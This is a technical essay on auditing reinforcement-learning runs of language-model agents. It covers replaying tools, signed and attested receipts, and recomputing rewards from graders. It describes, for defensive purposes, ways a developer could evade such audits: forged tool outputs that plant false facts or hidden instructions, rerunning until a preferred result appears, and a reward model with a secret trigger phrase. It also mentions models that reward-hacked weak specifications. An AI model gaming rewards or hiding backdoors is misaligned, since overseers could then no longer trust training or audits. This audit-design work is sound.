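The checks described so far do not verify tool output. A scoring check, for example, tests only the tokens that the model wrote, so a prover who invented a search result could still pass. To check tool output, the verifier has to run the environment again or find other evidence of where the text came from. Its options depend on the kind of environment.

### From pure functions to people

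A pure function, such as a calculator, is the easiest environment to re-execute because it always returns the same output for the same input. A search tool over a fixed collection of documents comes close. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, trained a 0.8-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. To repeat every search, a verifier would need both the same copy and the same index. The exact index was too slow under the training load, so they used a compressed one, whose recall they reported as 96 to 99 percent of the exact index's. A verifier using the exact index would therefore get different passages for some queries.

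Seeded simulators have a changing state and use random numbers, but all of those numbers come from a recorded seed. *NetForge RL* (2026) describes a simulated computer network for training cyber-defence agents. Timestamps in the simulator's logs advance from a starting time set by the seed, so they don't depend on the host computer's clock. Observations and rewards repeat bit for bit, and an automated test checks this by comparing a hash of the whole stream.

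Coding agents usually train in containers, which are isolated workspaces with their own files and programs. A container can start from identical files every time, but the programs inside it may read the clock, run threads in a varying order, or download something. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, trained a coding agent with a method that needs repeatable sandboxes. They ran each candidate task three times and kept only those with consistent results, which removed 6.8 percent of one pool of tasks. Three runs will usually miss rare failures. A test that fails one time in 20 gives the same result in all three runs about 86 percent of the time.

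The machine used for a replay can also affect the result. In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) re-ran 1,929 archived test evaluations of coding agents in containers with no network access. In 23 cases, the archived verdict differed from all six reruns on the first machine, but seven of those disagreements disappeared on a second machine. Rebuilding the container images changed 16 verdicts.

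Live services change without the prover's involvement. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) describes a benchmark that uses Tavily, a commercial search service. The same query can return different excerpts in a different order on different days, because web pages change and Tavily can update its ranking software without notice. A verifier who repeats a search a month later and gets different results therefore learns almost nothing about the prover.

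Interactions with people and physical equipment are even harder to replay. A customer-service agent might learn from conversations with real customers, or a robot arm from attempts to pick up objects. These can't be repeated exactly, because the customer would remember the first conversation and the gripper wears down, so only a record remains. Some developers have a language model play the human or the tool instead. *TVCACHE* (Vijaya Kumar, Kataria and colleagues, 2026) cites Kimi K2 as a model trained with simulated tool responses. A verifier can regenerate or score such responses like any other model output, provided that the prover also commits to the simulating model's weights and seeds.

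Developers can make other environments easier to verify by replacing a live service with a frozen copy. *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training* (2026) describes an agent that trained on a snapshot of the web and used live search only afterwards. Evidence is mixed on how much this lowers performance. *ProMMSearchAgent* (2026) compares two otherwise identical agents after one pass through the training data. The one trained with live Google results scored 1.88 points higher on average, but its training took 13 times as long. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) reports that agents trained on the live web consistently beat those trained on static or simulated data. Those agents came from different research groups and their training also differed in other ways, so the controlled comparison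 in *ProMMSearchAgent* is better evidence about the effect of freezing the web, although it covers only one kind of agent and a short training run.

### Minimal traces of game-playing agents

Researchers had worked out replay for games, which suit it unusually well, before language-model agents became common. In *Reliable validation of Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2022), Müller-Brockhausen, Plaat and Preuss wanted reviewers to be able to check published scores without repeating the training, so they stored a "minimal trace" of the game's initial settings, including its random seed, and the list of actions. Feeding the actions back into the game reproduces every screen and reward.

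In one experiment, agents trained for a million steps on each of several games. For Atari Pong, the full record of screens, actions and rewards took up about 94 gigabytes, while the minimal trace took up 8 megabytes. Re-simulating Pong took 6 percent of the original training time, and the figure ranged from under 1 percent to 22 percent across all the environments.

Ten of the eleven environments reproduced their full traces in every test. In BipedalWalker, a physics simulation of a two-legged robot, 5 of 100 re-simulations gave a different trace because of rounding errors. Rounding can therefore make a replay differ from the original even when the environment uses no network or threads and its seed is known.

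This method would save much less storage for a coding agent. Pong's screens are thousands of times larger than its actions, but a coding agent's observations are mostly text, which the trainer's log has to contain anyway. Agents that read screenshots would benefit more.

Müller-Brockhausen and colleagues acknowledge that a minimal trace cannot show where the actions came from. A person could have written them, and the game would still return the claimed score. For a language-model agent, a scoring check can provide evidence of where the actions came from.

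### Playing back a log and running the environment again

A verifier can use a log of tool calls in two ways. In playback, it returns the recorded observations to the model without running any tools. In re-execution, it runs the tools again and compares their outputs with the log. Agent software often uses the term "replay" for both. *PACE* (2026) describes a system for restricting what agents can do with tools. It distinguishes a replay that uses stored model outputs and tool events from a "live replay", which calls the model again and which it classes as a non-deterministic replication.

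Syed and Silaghi (2026) built a strict form of playback in *Pollard*. Each step's identifier is a hash of its input, type and attempt number, and the identifier of the step before it. If the log contains a result under that identifier, the software returns the result without running the tool. Otherwise it stops with an error. In 155 tests, this mode never made an outside call.

The identifier has to cover the whole history because a tool's output depends on what happened earlier. In an example from Vijaya Kumar and colleagues, an agent prints a file, edits it, and prints it again. The two print commands are identical, but the correct outputs differ. Software that looked up results by command alone would return the old text the second time.

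Playback ends at the first action that differs from the log. If the original agent ran `pytest tests/test_dates.py` and a rounding difference leads the regenerated agent to run `pytest tests/` instead, the log has no output for the new command. The verifier can restore the environment and run that command, but this produces a new rollout, which cannot confirm the old one.

Measurements from *TVCACHE* suggest how soon two attempts at the same task diverge. The system reuses a tool result whenever an earlier attempt at the task made exactly the same sequence of calls. In training on terminal tasks, models attempted each task four or eight times in each of ten passes. On average, only 14 to 25 percent of calls could reuse a recorded result, depending on the model and the difficulty. The rate was 64 percent for questions about videos, where the agent had only a few tools. These attempts used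 fresh random numbers and a changing policy, so they diverged sooner than a careful regeneration would. But they show that a log covers only a small part of the possible actions, even with dozens of attempts per task.

The verifier can avoid the problem by checking the model and the environment separately. To check the model, it feeds the model the logged observations and scores the logged actions. To check the environment, it runs the logged actions and compares the observations, as in a minimal trace. The regenerated model never interacts with the re-executed environment, so a small difference in one does not affect the other. Differences can still build up inside the environment, for instance if the wrong package version is installed at the start. Restoring a snapshot before each call prevents this buildup.

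### Why verl leaves out tool use

Hu and colleagues give two reasons why verl's deterministic mode cannot make rollouts with tools bitwise reproducible. First, the tool-using code gives each rollout a random identifier and no priority, so verl's fixed rules for scheduling requests don't apply to it. Programmers could fix this. The second reason, which they consider inherent to rollouts with tools, is that tool calls vary in duration. A call may take 2.1 seconds in one run and 2.4 in the next, so the model's next request reaches the inference engine at a different time, perhaps after another rollout's request instead of before it. The order of arrival affects which requests the engine processes together, and that changes how ordinary kernels round.

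The mode's batch-invariant kernels should remove the effect on rounding. Differences can still come from the seeds, which depend on the engine copy. If a slow tool leads the load balancer to send a request to another copy, that copy draws different random numbers. Deriving the seed from the prompt, the attempt and the turn would make it independent of the copy. A batch-invariant engine should then give the same tokens for the same context, whatever order the requests arrive in.

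Timing can still affect a training run in other ways. A tool that exceeds its time limit returns an error instead of a result. A trainer that keeps the first 512 rollouts to finish, like Yang and colleagues', will keep a different set if the tools run at different speeds. In asynchronous training, a delayed request may reach the engine after new weights have arrived. A second run with live tools would therefore need fixed rules for these three cases, and the tools would have to return the same text.

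Regenerating a logged run is easier, because the verifier can follow a recorded schedule of which requests shared each forward pass, which engine copy ran them, and which weights it had loaded. The verifier inserts each recorded tool output at the recorded point, so it doesn't have to wait for any tool. Each tool result enters the engine as a block of new text, often in the same pass as single tokens from other rollouts, so the schedule needs the extra detail that Cankaya requires for mixed batches. A recorded schedule removes the obstacle to regenerating a logged rollout with ordinary kernels, but it doesn't make a fresh run repeatable.

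### Trace replay as a load test

Engineers also replay agent logs to test whether their servers can handle realistic traffic. Gretz, Halfon and colleagues (2026), in *Validation-Driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads*, measured how closely such replays match the original sessions. They recorded a coding agent using GLM-5.3 on 40 hardware-design tasks and a DeepSeek model on 40 security tasks. They then replayed the recordings and, for comparison, reran the agent on the same tasks with live tools.

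In a replay, the model generates new text at each turn, and the software puts that text into the next request. The software inserts the recorded tool results instead of running the tools, and it steers the model toward the recorded choice of tool. For each session, Gretz and colleagues divided the number of tokens in the replay by the number in the recording. The table gives the 95th percentile of this ratio, which only one session in 20 exceeded.

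| Measure at the 95th percentile | Replay of the log | New run with live tools |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens, compared with the recording | 1.28–2.04 times | 3.84–4.52 times |
| Input tokens, compared with the recording | at most 1.18 times | up to 4.98 times |

The typical session was much closer, with median ratios between 0.74 and 1.05 for replays and between 1.01 and 1.16 for new runs. The large differences came from a minority of sessions in which the agent took a much longer route the second time.

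These results concern load fidelity, meaning how well a replay reproduces the amount of work a server has to do. They don't show whether the recording is genuine. A forged log would replay just as smoothly, because the software inserts the log's tool results without checking them. The method also hides differences that a verifier would want to see. If the model issues a call to read a different file during the replay, it still receives the contents of the original file, and the session continues with a call and result that no real environment would have produced together.

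Tool choices in the new runs overlapped with the recorded ones by only 20 to 30 percent per turn. An honest developer who ran the same agent twice would get very different sessions, so a mismatch between live runs is poor evidence of cheating.

### A coding agent with three kinds of tool

Suppose a coding agent has to repair a program that handles dates. It installs a package, searches the web for an error message, edits the code and runs the tests. One test fails about one time in 20 because its result depends on which of two threads finishes first. It fails in this rollout, and the agent adds a lock to the code in its next turn.

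| Turn | Snapshot beforehand | Log | Evidence of origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install a package | files and running programs | the command, the version installed, and a copy and hash of every downloaded file | a hash or signature published by the package index |
| Search the web | no snapshot reaches the search service | the exact request, the time, the raw response, and the text given to the model | a receipt from the service or a notarised connection |
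| Run the tests | files, running programs and their memory | the command, full output, exit code, time, and processor and memory limits | an attested sandbox |

The installation is the easiest of the three turns to repeat, as long as the prover keeps the files. The agent requested a package without naming a version, so the installer used the newest one, which may be different a month later. The package's dependencies can change in the same way.

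A developer who prepares a local store of packages before training can't know which ones the agent will choose. Ding and colleagues tested this with Go programs. For tasks where the reference solution changed a dependency, they built a store containing only what that solution needed. Of 15 correct patches by other models, six failed with this store and passed once the patches' own dependencies were added. The researchers had picked these tasks because they were likely to cause trouble, so this isn't a typical failure rate. For replay, the prover therefore has to save what each rollout downloaded. Li and colleagues' training system used a fixed package mirror and a layer that replays recorded web responses.

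For a web search, the prover should keep the raw response as well as the text given to the model, because tools often shorten or reformat results. If another language model summarises the pages, as in some research agents, that model is part of the environment, and the verifier needs its weights, prompt and seed too. The verifier can then re-execute every step after the response arrived, but can't recover what the search service held that day.

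The flaky test does not need a live service, but one rerun will probably pass and appear to contradict the log. The agent's next action, adding the lock, makes sense only after a failure. The verifier can restore the snapshot and run the test 100 times. If the test fails about five times, the logged failure is plausible. If it never fails, the log looks doubtful, because a test with a 5 percent failure rate has only a 0.6 percent chance of passing 100 times in a row. The reruns need the original processor limits, since contention can change which thread finishes first.

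Such a check gives the prover the same freedom as an unfixed sampling seed, because the prover could rerun the test until it failed and log only that run. The verifier can detect this by comparing failure rates across many rollouts, but not if the prover tampered with only a few.

*TVCACHE* reuses a cached tool result only after the same sequence of calls, which ensures the right result only if the tools are deterministic. If one attempt hits an intermittent failure, later attempts with the same history will all receive that failure from the cache. The log should therefore mark reused results and identify the execution that produced each one, so that the verifier doesn't count one failure as several.

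### What a snapshot has to contain

Restoring a workspace requires restoring its running programs as well as its files. *DeltaBox* (2026) notes that if only the files are rolled back, a running program still holds in memory contents that are no longer on the disk. In *BunshinRL*, Huang, Srivatsa and colleagues (2026) built a system that copies a whole container while it is running, including the tree of running programs, their memory and open files, the connections between programs, and the state of the graphical interface.

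The alternative is to start from the first snapshot and repeat every command. This takes less storage, but Huang and colleagues note that repeated calls may give different results because of timing, background activity or remote responses. Neither method can undo what the agent did outside the workspace, such as posting a message or changing a remote database.

Full snapshots would take a lot of storage at scale. Huang and colleagues use 4 gigabytes of memory per sandbox as an example for agents that operate desktop programs. At that size, one snapshot for each of the 1,024 rollouts in an update of the running example would take about 4 terabytes, almost three times as much as a checkpoint of the model and optimizer. Taking a snapshot after each of 30 tool calls per rollout would bring the total to about 120 terabytes per update.

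*BunshinRL* reduces this by storing only what each call changed and by sharing unchanged data between attempts at the same task. It can also save snapshots at selected points and repeat the calls in between. A prover could save a snapshot just before each call that is slow or unlikely to repeat, such as the flaky test, and let the verifier re-execute the rest. But the saved changes add up over a million rollouts. Huang and colleagues also designed the system to speed up training, where operators can discard old snapshots. In an audit, the prover must keep them until the verifier has chosen its sample.

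### Did the service send this response?

A committed log supports the claim that the model received a particular response. A scoring check adds evidence by measuring how probable the model's next tokens are given the logged response. If the prover had later swapped in a different response, those tokens would often be improbable.

Neither check shows that the service sent the response. The prover could have written a fake search result and given it to the model during training. The model's later tokens would be consistent with the fake result, because they were generated with it in context. A developer could use this to train a model on false facts or hidden instructions while claiming to have used ordinary web pages.

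A signature helps a verifier only if the prover doesn't have the signing key. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the software that runs an agent's tools signs a receipt for each call, with hashes of the input and output. The model doesn't have the key, so it can't forge a receipt for a call that never happened. This protects the operator of the software from a hallucinating model, but it doesn't protect a verifier from the operator, who has the key.

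According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic and Google sign parts of their models' reasoning, and Google also signs tool calls. These signatures let each company recognise its own output when a customer sends it back, but they do not prove to an outside party where the output came from.

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service itself sign a receipt for each response. A search service would hash the request and the response, put the hashes in a receipt signed with its own key, encrypt the receipt for the agent's owner, and publish it in a public log that outside witnesses countersign. If the prover altered the response, it would no longer match the hash in the receipt. Since the receipt contains only hashes, the prover must still keep the full text.

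The receipt also includes a hash of the agent's access token. If the prover used a separate token for each rollout, the receipts would tie each response to its rollout, and repeated searches under one token would be visible in the public log. The prover could still make trial searches under undeclared tokens and keep the rollouts it liked.

Figuera lists other weaknesses. A service can collude with the operator, and an agent that never calls a participating service leaves no receipts. The protocol also depends on services adopting it, which they currently have no reason to do.

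Notarised connections require no changes to the server, which sees a normal connection. Ordinary web encryption does not leave the client with proof of what a server sent, because both sides hold the same session keys and the client could fake a transcript afterwards. In the TLSNotary protocol, the client and a third party called a notary jointly carry out the client's side of the cryptography, so the notary can sign the session without reading it (*A Comprehensive Review of TLSNotary Protocol*, 2024). The client can later reveal selected parts of the session, which would let a prover hide its account credentials from the verifier.

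Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) tested this in *VET Your Agent* on agents that call commercial services. Notarised calls typically took less than three times as long as direct ones. In training, the prover would have to notarise every call, because it can't know which ones the verifier will pick. That would be about 5 million calls if every rollout in the running example made five searches. The verifier also has to trust the notary not to help the prover.

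A recording proxy needs fewer resources. It sits between the agent and its tools and saves everything that passes through. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) describes one that runs as a separate program, signs each call, and adds it to a hash tree, so that anyone with an earlier copy of the tree's root can detect a later change. If the prover controls the proxy and its key, it can still record a response that no service sent. Similarly, Syed and Silaghi point out that an operator can replace an entire stored log unless somebody else holds its final hash.

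A verifier could run the proxy itself, but it would then handle the prover's confidential traffic. It could also monitor the network from outside. Otherwise, the prover can run the proxy in a trusted execution environment, a protected region of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot read or change. In a process called attestation, the processor hashes the program as it loads and signs a statement containing the hash. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) explains that, if the program is public, a verifier learns that this exact program ran and produced this output from this input. Grigor and colleagues found that an attested proxy had lower overhead than notarised connections, and they consider it often sufficient for public data such as price feeds.

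Attestation can cover a sandbox as well as a proxy. For the flaky test, it can show that the declared test program ran in the declared container and failed. The measurement covers only what was present at loading, so the measured program has to hash any files added later, such as the package the agent installed, and include the hashes in its signed record. It also has to number every execution, or the prover could run the test repeatedly and submit only the failure.

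Attestation identifies the program that ran but doesn't show that it does what the prover claims. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) notes that a measurement is useful only if the verifier can connect it to examined source code, and that attackers with physical access or side channels may still extract secrets from the hardware. A developer may also want to keep its training environment's code secret, in which case the verifier learns only the hash of the program that ran. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) suggests running two further steps in protected hardware. One compiles the secret source code and links it to the resulting program's measurement, and the other tests the same source code and signs the results. The verifier can then confirm, without seeing the code, that the running program was built from source code that passed the tests, but it still has to decide which tests would reveal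 a rigged environment.

Even a perfect signature does not show that the content of a response is accurate. A prover could publish misleading pages on its own website, let the agent find them, and obtain a genuine receipt for each one.

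## Graders and rewards

Once a verifier has checked that the policy wrote the logged tokens and that the tools returned the logged outputs, it still has to check the rewards. It can do this separately from the rest of the run, by giving each logged rollout to the declared grader and comparing the result with the logged reward. This doesn't require the policy's weights, and for many graders it takes little computation. (Research papers often call the grader a "verifier", which is confusing here because the grader is one of the things the verifier has to check.)

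A run can use several graders. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes training that used separate graders for mathematics, code and instruction following, and two more for general quality. The declaration therefore has to state which grader scored which prompts and how the trainer combined the scores.

| Grader | Can the verifier recompute the score? | What the prover has to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Answer matching | yes, apart from timeouts | reference answers, and the checker's code, version, settings, libraries and time limit |
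| Unit tests | usually | the test list, container image, hash seed, time zone, and time, processor and memory limits |
| Learned reward model | yes, under the recorded conditions | weights, input format, software, GPU type and batch sizes |
| Language-model judge at an outside service | only approximately, and only while the service offers that version | the full request and response, the settings and a signed receipt |
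| Human ratings | no | the instructions, exactly what the rater saw, and the signed rating |

### One changed grade

In GRPO, a rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation, so one wrong grade affects the whole group. If one of eight rollouts succeeds, its advantage is +2.65 and each of the seven failures gets −0.38. If the grader wrongly accepts one of the failures, the two accepted rollouts get +1.73 each and the other six get −0.58 each.

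The regraded rollout went from −0.38 to +1.73, so the trainer now encourages text it would have discouraged. The original success loses about a third of its weight. The trainer discourages the six remaining failures about one and a half times as strongly, although their rewards have not changed.

If the grader rejects the only success in a group of eight attempts, all eight rewards are zero and the group gives no reward signal. The trainer may still change the policy slightly, because many versions of GRPO include a term that pulls the policy towards a reference model.

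Esther Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured how much the choice of answer checker matters by scoring 24,998 groups of eight answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter model with four checkers and recomputing the advantages. Switching from the strictest checker to the most lenient changed the sign of at least one advantage in 0.83 percent of groups. This count appears to exclude groups that gave a training signal under only one of the two checkers. A group gives no signal when all eight rewards are equal, which happened in 67.0 percent of groups under the strictest checker and 64.8 percent under the most lenient, so at least 2.2 percent of groups gave a signal under only one of them.

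Each update in the running example has 128 groups. At these rates, about one group per update would contain a changed sign, and about three would gain or lose their signal. A verifier who used the wrong checker would therefore fail to reproduce almost every update.

### When small differences matter

Many graders give scores on a scale, and these scores can vary slightly between runs. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), when the same model graded the same submission three times, the highest and lowest scores differed by 6 percentage points on average. The effect of this variation on training depends on how the trainer turns scores into advantages.

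A threshold removes most small differences between scores. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) describes experiments that convert a reward model's scores into rewards of 0 or 1. With a cutoff of 0.5, a change from 0.8312 to 0.8311 has no effect, but a change from 0.5001 to 0.4999 turns a success into a failure.

A grade that requires several items to pass can be less consistent than the ratings of the individual items. *Into the Unknown* (2026) reports a test in which two judges each graded the same 52 AI-written research papers four times. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same rating all four times on 94.9 percent of the main rubric's items, compared with 89.7 percent for GPT-6 Astra. But Claude gave the same overall grade all four times to only 57.7 percent of papers, compared with 86.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Claude's inconsistent ratings were probably more often on the items that decided whether a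 paper passed.

Scores can change without changing the ranking. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), raising a judge's temperature from 0 to 1 increased the typical spread of repeated scores from 0.07 to 1.01, but the correlation between the judge's average scores and the true order of the responses stayed at about 0.88. However, those responses came from three widely separated levels, and noise can easily reverse the order of two similar responses.

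GRPO can also magnify tiny differences in reward. Suppose a reward model should give eight rollouts exactly 0.7000, but rounding gives one of them 0.7001. Dividing by the standard deviation produces advantages of +2.65 and −0.38, the same as for one real success among seven failures. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, gives a formula that adds a small constant to the divisor. With a constant of 0.0001, the advantages would shrink to +0.66 and −0.09. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, so the advantages would be below 0.0001. The verifier therefore needs both the formula and the constant.

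Some trainers drop groups whose rewards are all equal. Such a trainer would drop a group of eight if every score were 0.7000, but keep it if one were 0.7001. If the trainer replaces dropped groups with others, this difference in the fourth decimal place would change which prompts it trains on.

### Answer checkers and unit tests

Answer matching is the easiest kind of grading to replay, but a verifier needs the checker's version and settings as well as its name. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Esther Xin, 2026) paired correct mathematical answers with equivalent rewritten forms and gave the pairs to four checkers, which accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of them. Two configurations of the same library, math-verify, disagreed on 49.9 percent of the pairs. Many rejections came from details such as a full stop after the answer. Another checker allowed a relative error of 1 in 10,000, so when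 the correct answer was 10,000 or more, it accepted every answer that was off by one. A verifier running the same version of a checker with the same settings would reproduce these mistakes exactly.

Timeouts are harder to reproduce. The checker in *Localizing Credit at the Divergence* (2026) spends up to five seconds testing whether two expressions are mathematically equal. If it runs out of time, it compares their text instead. A correct answer written in a different form could pass on a fast machine and fail on a busy one. The log should record which comparison produced the verdict.

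Unit tests depend on more of their environment. Ding and colleagues' reruns contradicted 23 archived verdicts. Nine of these contradictions came from tests that fetch a web page, which the isolated containers couldn't reach, and seven from a later revision of the list of required tests. The other seven are unexplained, and only those disappeared on a second machine. Random variation played a smaller part, with only 2 of the 1,929 evaluations giving mixed results when repeated on the same machine. Cutting the processor allowance from four cores to a quarter of a core changed the majority verdict only for those two.

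Some variation is easy to remove once its cause is known. Li and colleagues removed 166 inconsistent tasks from the SWE-Gym collection. Most had tests that depended on the order of items in a set, on Python's randomized hashes, or on the time zone. A prover can fix the hash seed and time zone and record both.

The prover also has to keep the original tests, because public test suites change. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents. Fixing them raised agents' scores by up to 12 percentage points. Version 4.0 also changed the time, processor and memory limits. A verifier who downloaded the current version would be using a different grader from the one used in the run.

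Rewards for fast code can't be recomputed exactly, because running times vary. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, ranked programs by speed against human solutions. When they reran unchanged code on machines also running the training, its rank moved by 41.2 percentage points on average. With isolated machines and a more stable ranking method, scores moved by about 3 points. If the reward requires a program to be in the fastest 30 percent, one near that boundary can still pass one run and fail the next. The prover should therefore log the measured times, and the verifier has to allow a tolerance.

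### Reward models

A learned reward model doesn't sample tokens, so the verifier doesn't need a seed. The model's score can still change slightly with the batch, as a policy's probabilities can.

verl's deterministic mode avoids this by sending the reward model one request at a time. Hu and colleagues explain that the part of vLLM that serves reward models supports neither batch invariance nor the fixed priorities that verl uses to order rollout requests. The cost is a "severe throughput loss". They give no figure for it, but say that it can be significantly larger than the 10 to 30 percent for runs without a reward model.

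The loss is probably greatest for short responses, because processing them one at a time leaves a GPU mostly idle. A single rollout of 16,384 tokens is enough to keep it busy. In the running example, an 8-billion-parameter reward model would take about two-thirds of a second per rollout at 400 trillion operations per second, or 11 minutes for a full update on one GPU. The prover could also keep normal batching and record the batch sizes, as Cankaya did for text generation.

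### Proving the score of a secret reward model

A company that sells access to a reward model may not want to give anyone its weights. *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that returns a cryptographic proof with each score. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights. It then runs the model in integer arithmetic, proves each multiplication and table lookup, and combines these proofs with identifiers for the request, the weights and the numerical settings. An auditor can check the result without having the full weights or running the model.

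The request identifier stops the provider from attaching an old proof to a new request. In a comparison on two small models, a general-purpose proof of inference remained valid after six kinds of substitution, including a swapped request identifier and a swapped model commitment, all of which the new system rejected.

Liao and colleagues measured the cost on one A100 processor:

| Size of reward model | Input length | Running the model in integers | Total time with proof |
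|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 256 tokens | 1.3 seconds | 49.8 seconds |
| 1 billion | 1,024 tokens | 6.9 seconds | 94.3 seconds |
| 3 billion | 512 tokens | 5.6 seconds | 122.9 seconds |
| 8 billion | 512 tokens | 11.1 seconds | 206.1 seconds |

Most of the time needed to generate a proof goes into showing that the weights in the calculation match the commitment. Checking a proof takes 2 to 5 seconds. Generating proofs for the 10,240 rollouts in ten updates of the running example would take about 590 processor-hours at 206 seconds each, more than eight times as long as replaying the ten weight updates. The actual time would be higher, because those rollouts are 16 times as long as the longest inputs that Liao and colleagues tested. If the verifier can see the weights, rerunning the reward model takes far less computation than generating the proofs.

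The current proof also does not cover the conversion of text into the numbers that enter the model's layers. A dishonest provider could therefore compute a valid proof for one text and present the resulting score as that of another.

Integer arithmetic also changes the scores. In tests on 200 pairs of responses per setting, the integer version and the ordinary model preferred different responses in 1 to 6.5 percent of pairs. The trainer would therefore have to use the proved scores, or the proofs would not match the rewards in the log.

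### Judges at an outside service

Many runs use a general language model as a judge. If the prover runs the judge on its own machines, a verifier can replay it as it would a policy. The judge in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B, ran locally on fixed hardware and software at temperature zero, and its output was "(almost) deterministic". Larger judges can also have public weights, such as GPT-OSS-120B, which *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) used to compute rewards during training.

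When a grader runs on an outside service, neither the prover nor the verifier controls the hardware, the batches or the model version. Setting the temperature to zero makes the grades more repeatable, but not always enough. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 marked 60 essays several times at temperature zero, and only about 10 percent of the marks were identical across runs. Marks for structured questions hardly changed. Some services don't allow a temperature of zero. The gpt-5 models tested in *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026) require a temperature of at least 1, and *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 rejects requests at zero.

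While the judge is still available, a verifier can repeat a request many times to check whether the logged verdict is plausible. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave two OpenAI models 29 tasks and asked them 50 times per task which of two good answers was better. On average, 13.6 percent of verdicts differed from the majority for that task. Eleven repeats were enough, on average, for a majority vote to match the result of all 50 with 95 percent probability. As with a flaky test, the prover could also repeat the request and log only the verdict it prefers, unless the service signs numbered receipts.

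The log must contain everything the judge read. In *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), a model graded chat-based exams turn by turn, building up an assessment. When the researchers gave complete transcripts to a different judge, only 35 percent of its grades matched the original ones. They repeated the test with the original model and found that the change in procedure had caused the difference. To replay such a judge, a verifier needs the judge's accumulated notes as well as the transcript.

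Once a provider withdraws the model version that graded a run, nobody outside the company can recompute its verdicts. The verifier can try a substitute, but its grades will only partly agree with the originals. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) reports that another judge with the same instructions gave the same grade in 81.2 percent of cases and raised the average score from 0.414 to 0.471. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which would cancel a uniform increase but not disagreements about particular rollouts. In the study of financial text, substitute judges agreed with the original grades 89 to 94 percent of the time. If a substitute independently matched each verdict 90 percent of the time, all eight verdicts in a group would match only 43 percent of the time.

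A substitute judge can show whether the logged rewards are plausible overall, but it can't reproduce the advantages. A prover who expects an audit should use a judge with public weights, or get the service to agree to keep the judge version until the audit is over.

### Human ratings

A person who rates the same response twice may remember the first rating, and a different person may disagree. Yagubyan cites earlier research in which human evaluators of generated text were inconsistent on about 20 percent of comparisons. Agreement can be much higher on factual questions. Two annotators working for Esther Xin gave the same verdict on all 200 mathematical answers they both checked, though Xin considers this level of agreement unusually high. New raters could therefore check many individual grades in mathematics, but on matters of taste they could only show whether the logged ratings look typical.

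Replacing human graders with a model would change some rewards. In *ShellBench* (2026), a language-model judge matched the graders' consensus on 89.9 percent of narrowly defined decisions.

For each human rating, the prover should keep the instructions, the exact text of the responses in the order the rater saw them, and the rating, signed with a key that the prover doesn't hold. Developers often use human ratings only to train a reward model, which then scores the rollouts. In that case, the verifier can replay the reward model's training as ordinary supervised training on the logged ratings and recompute the rewards with the resulting model, but it still has to trust that the log accurately records the ratings people gave.

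### Whether the grader is acceptable

A grader can give the same score every time and still reward the wrong thing. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a program checked whether the models' code met a formal specification. The average reward rose from 2.2 to 58.1 percent during training, but the models had learned to exploit weak specifications instead of writing the intended programs. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with a deliberately faulty grader that rewarded answers containing the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent under a correct grader.

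Even a grader that works as its designers intended can reward behaviour that an agreement forbids. For example, two states might agree not to train models to break into computers. A grader that runs the model's attack on a test server and returns 1 if it obtains a password would be short, deterministic and easy to replay. Every reward would match in the replay, even though the run violated the agreement.

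The verifier therefore has to examine what the grader rewards. It can read an answer checker, a set of tests or a judge's written instructions. It can't read a reward model's weights the same way, so it has to test the model on examples of permitted and forbidden behaviour. Such tests could miss a reward model trained to give high scores only when a secret phrase appears.

Reading the rollouts with the largest advantages is also useful, because it shows what the trainer reinforced. In the running example, one rollout from each update would total about 16 million tokens, so the verifier would need a language model to help read them and would have to decide how far to trust that model's judgement.

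## What a successful replay proves about the run

The verifier replays a sample of weight updates, scores or regenerates the rollouts, re-executes the tools where it can, and recomputes the rewards. If every check passes, it still has to decide whether the run happened the way the developer declared.

Choi and colleagues distinguish two properties of a prover's declaration, faithfulness and uniqueness. A declaration is faithful if the declared work gives the declared result. It is unique if the prover could not find another faithful declaration, with different data, that gives the same weights. Faithfulness alone proves little, because a prover could declare the finished weights as the run's starting point. The verifier would then have nothing to replay, so the check could not fail. Baker and colleagues define uniqueness to mean that, in practice, nobody can produce a faithful declaration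 without doing the declared work.

Replay is direct evidence of faithfulness, but uniqueness depends on how much freedom the prover had to shape the inputs. In pretraining, Choi and colleagues remove most of that freedom with hash-derived initial weights and data order. Neither method applies to reinforcement learning, because it starts from an already trained model and generates its own data.

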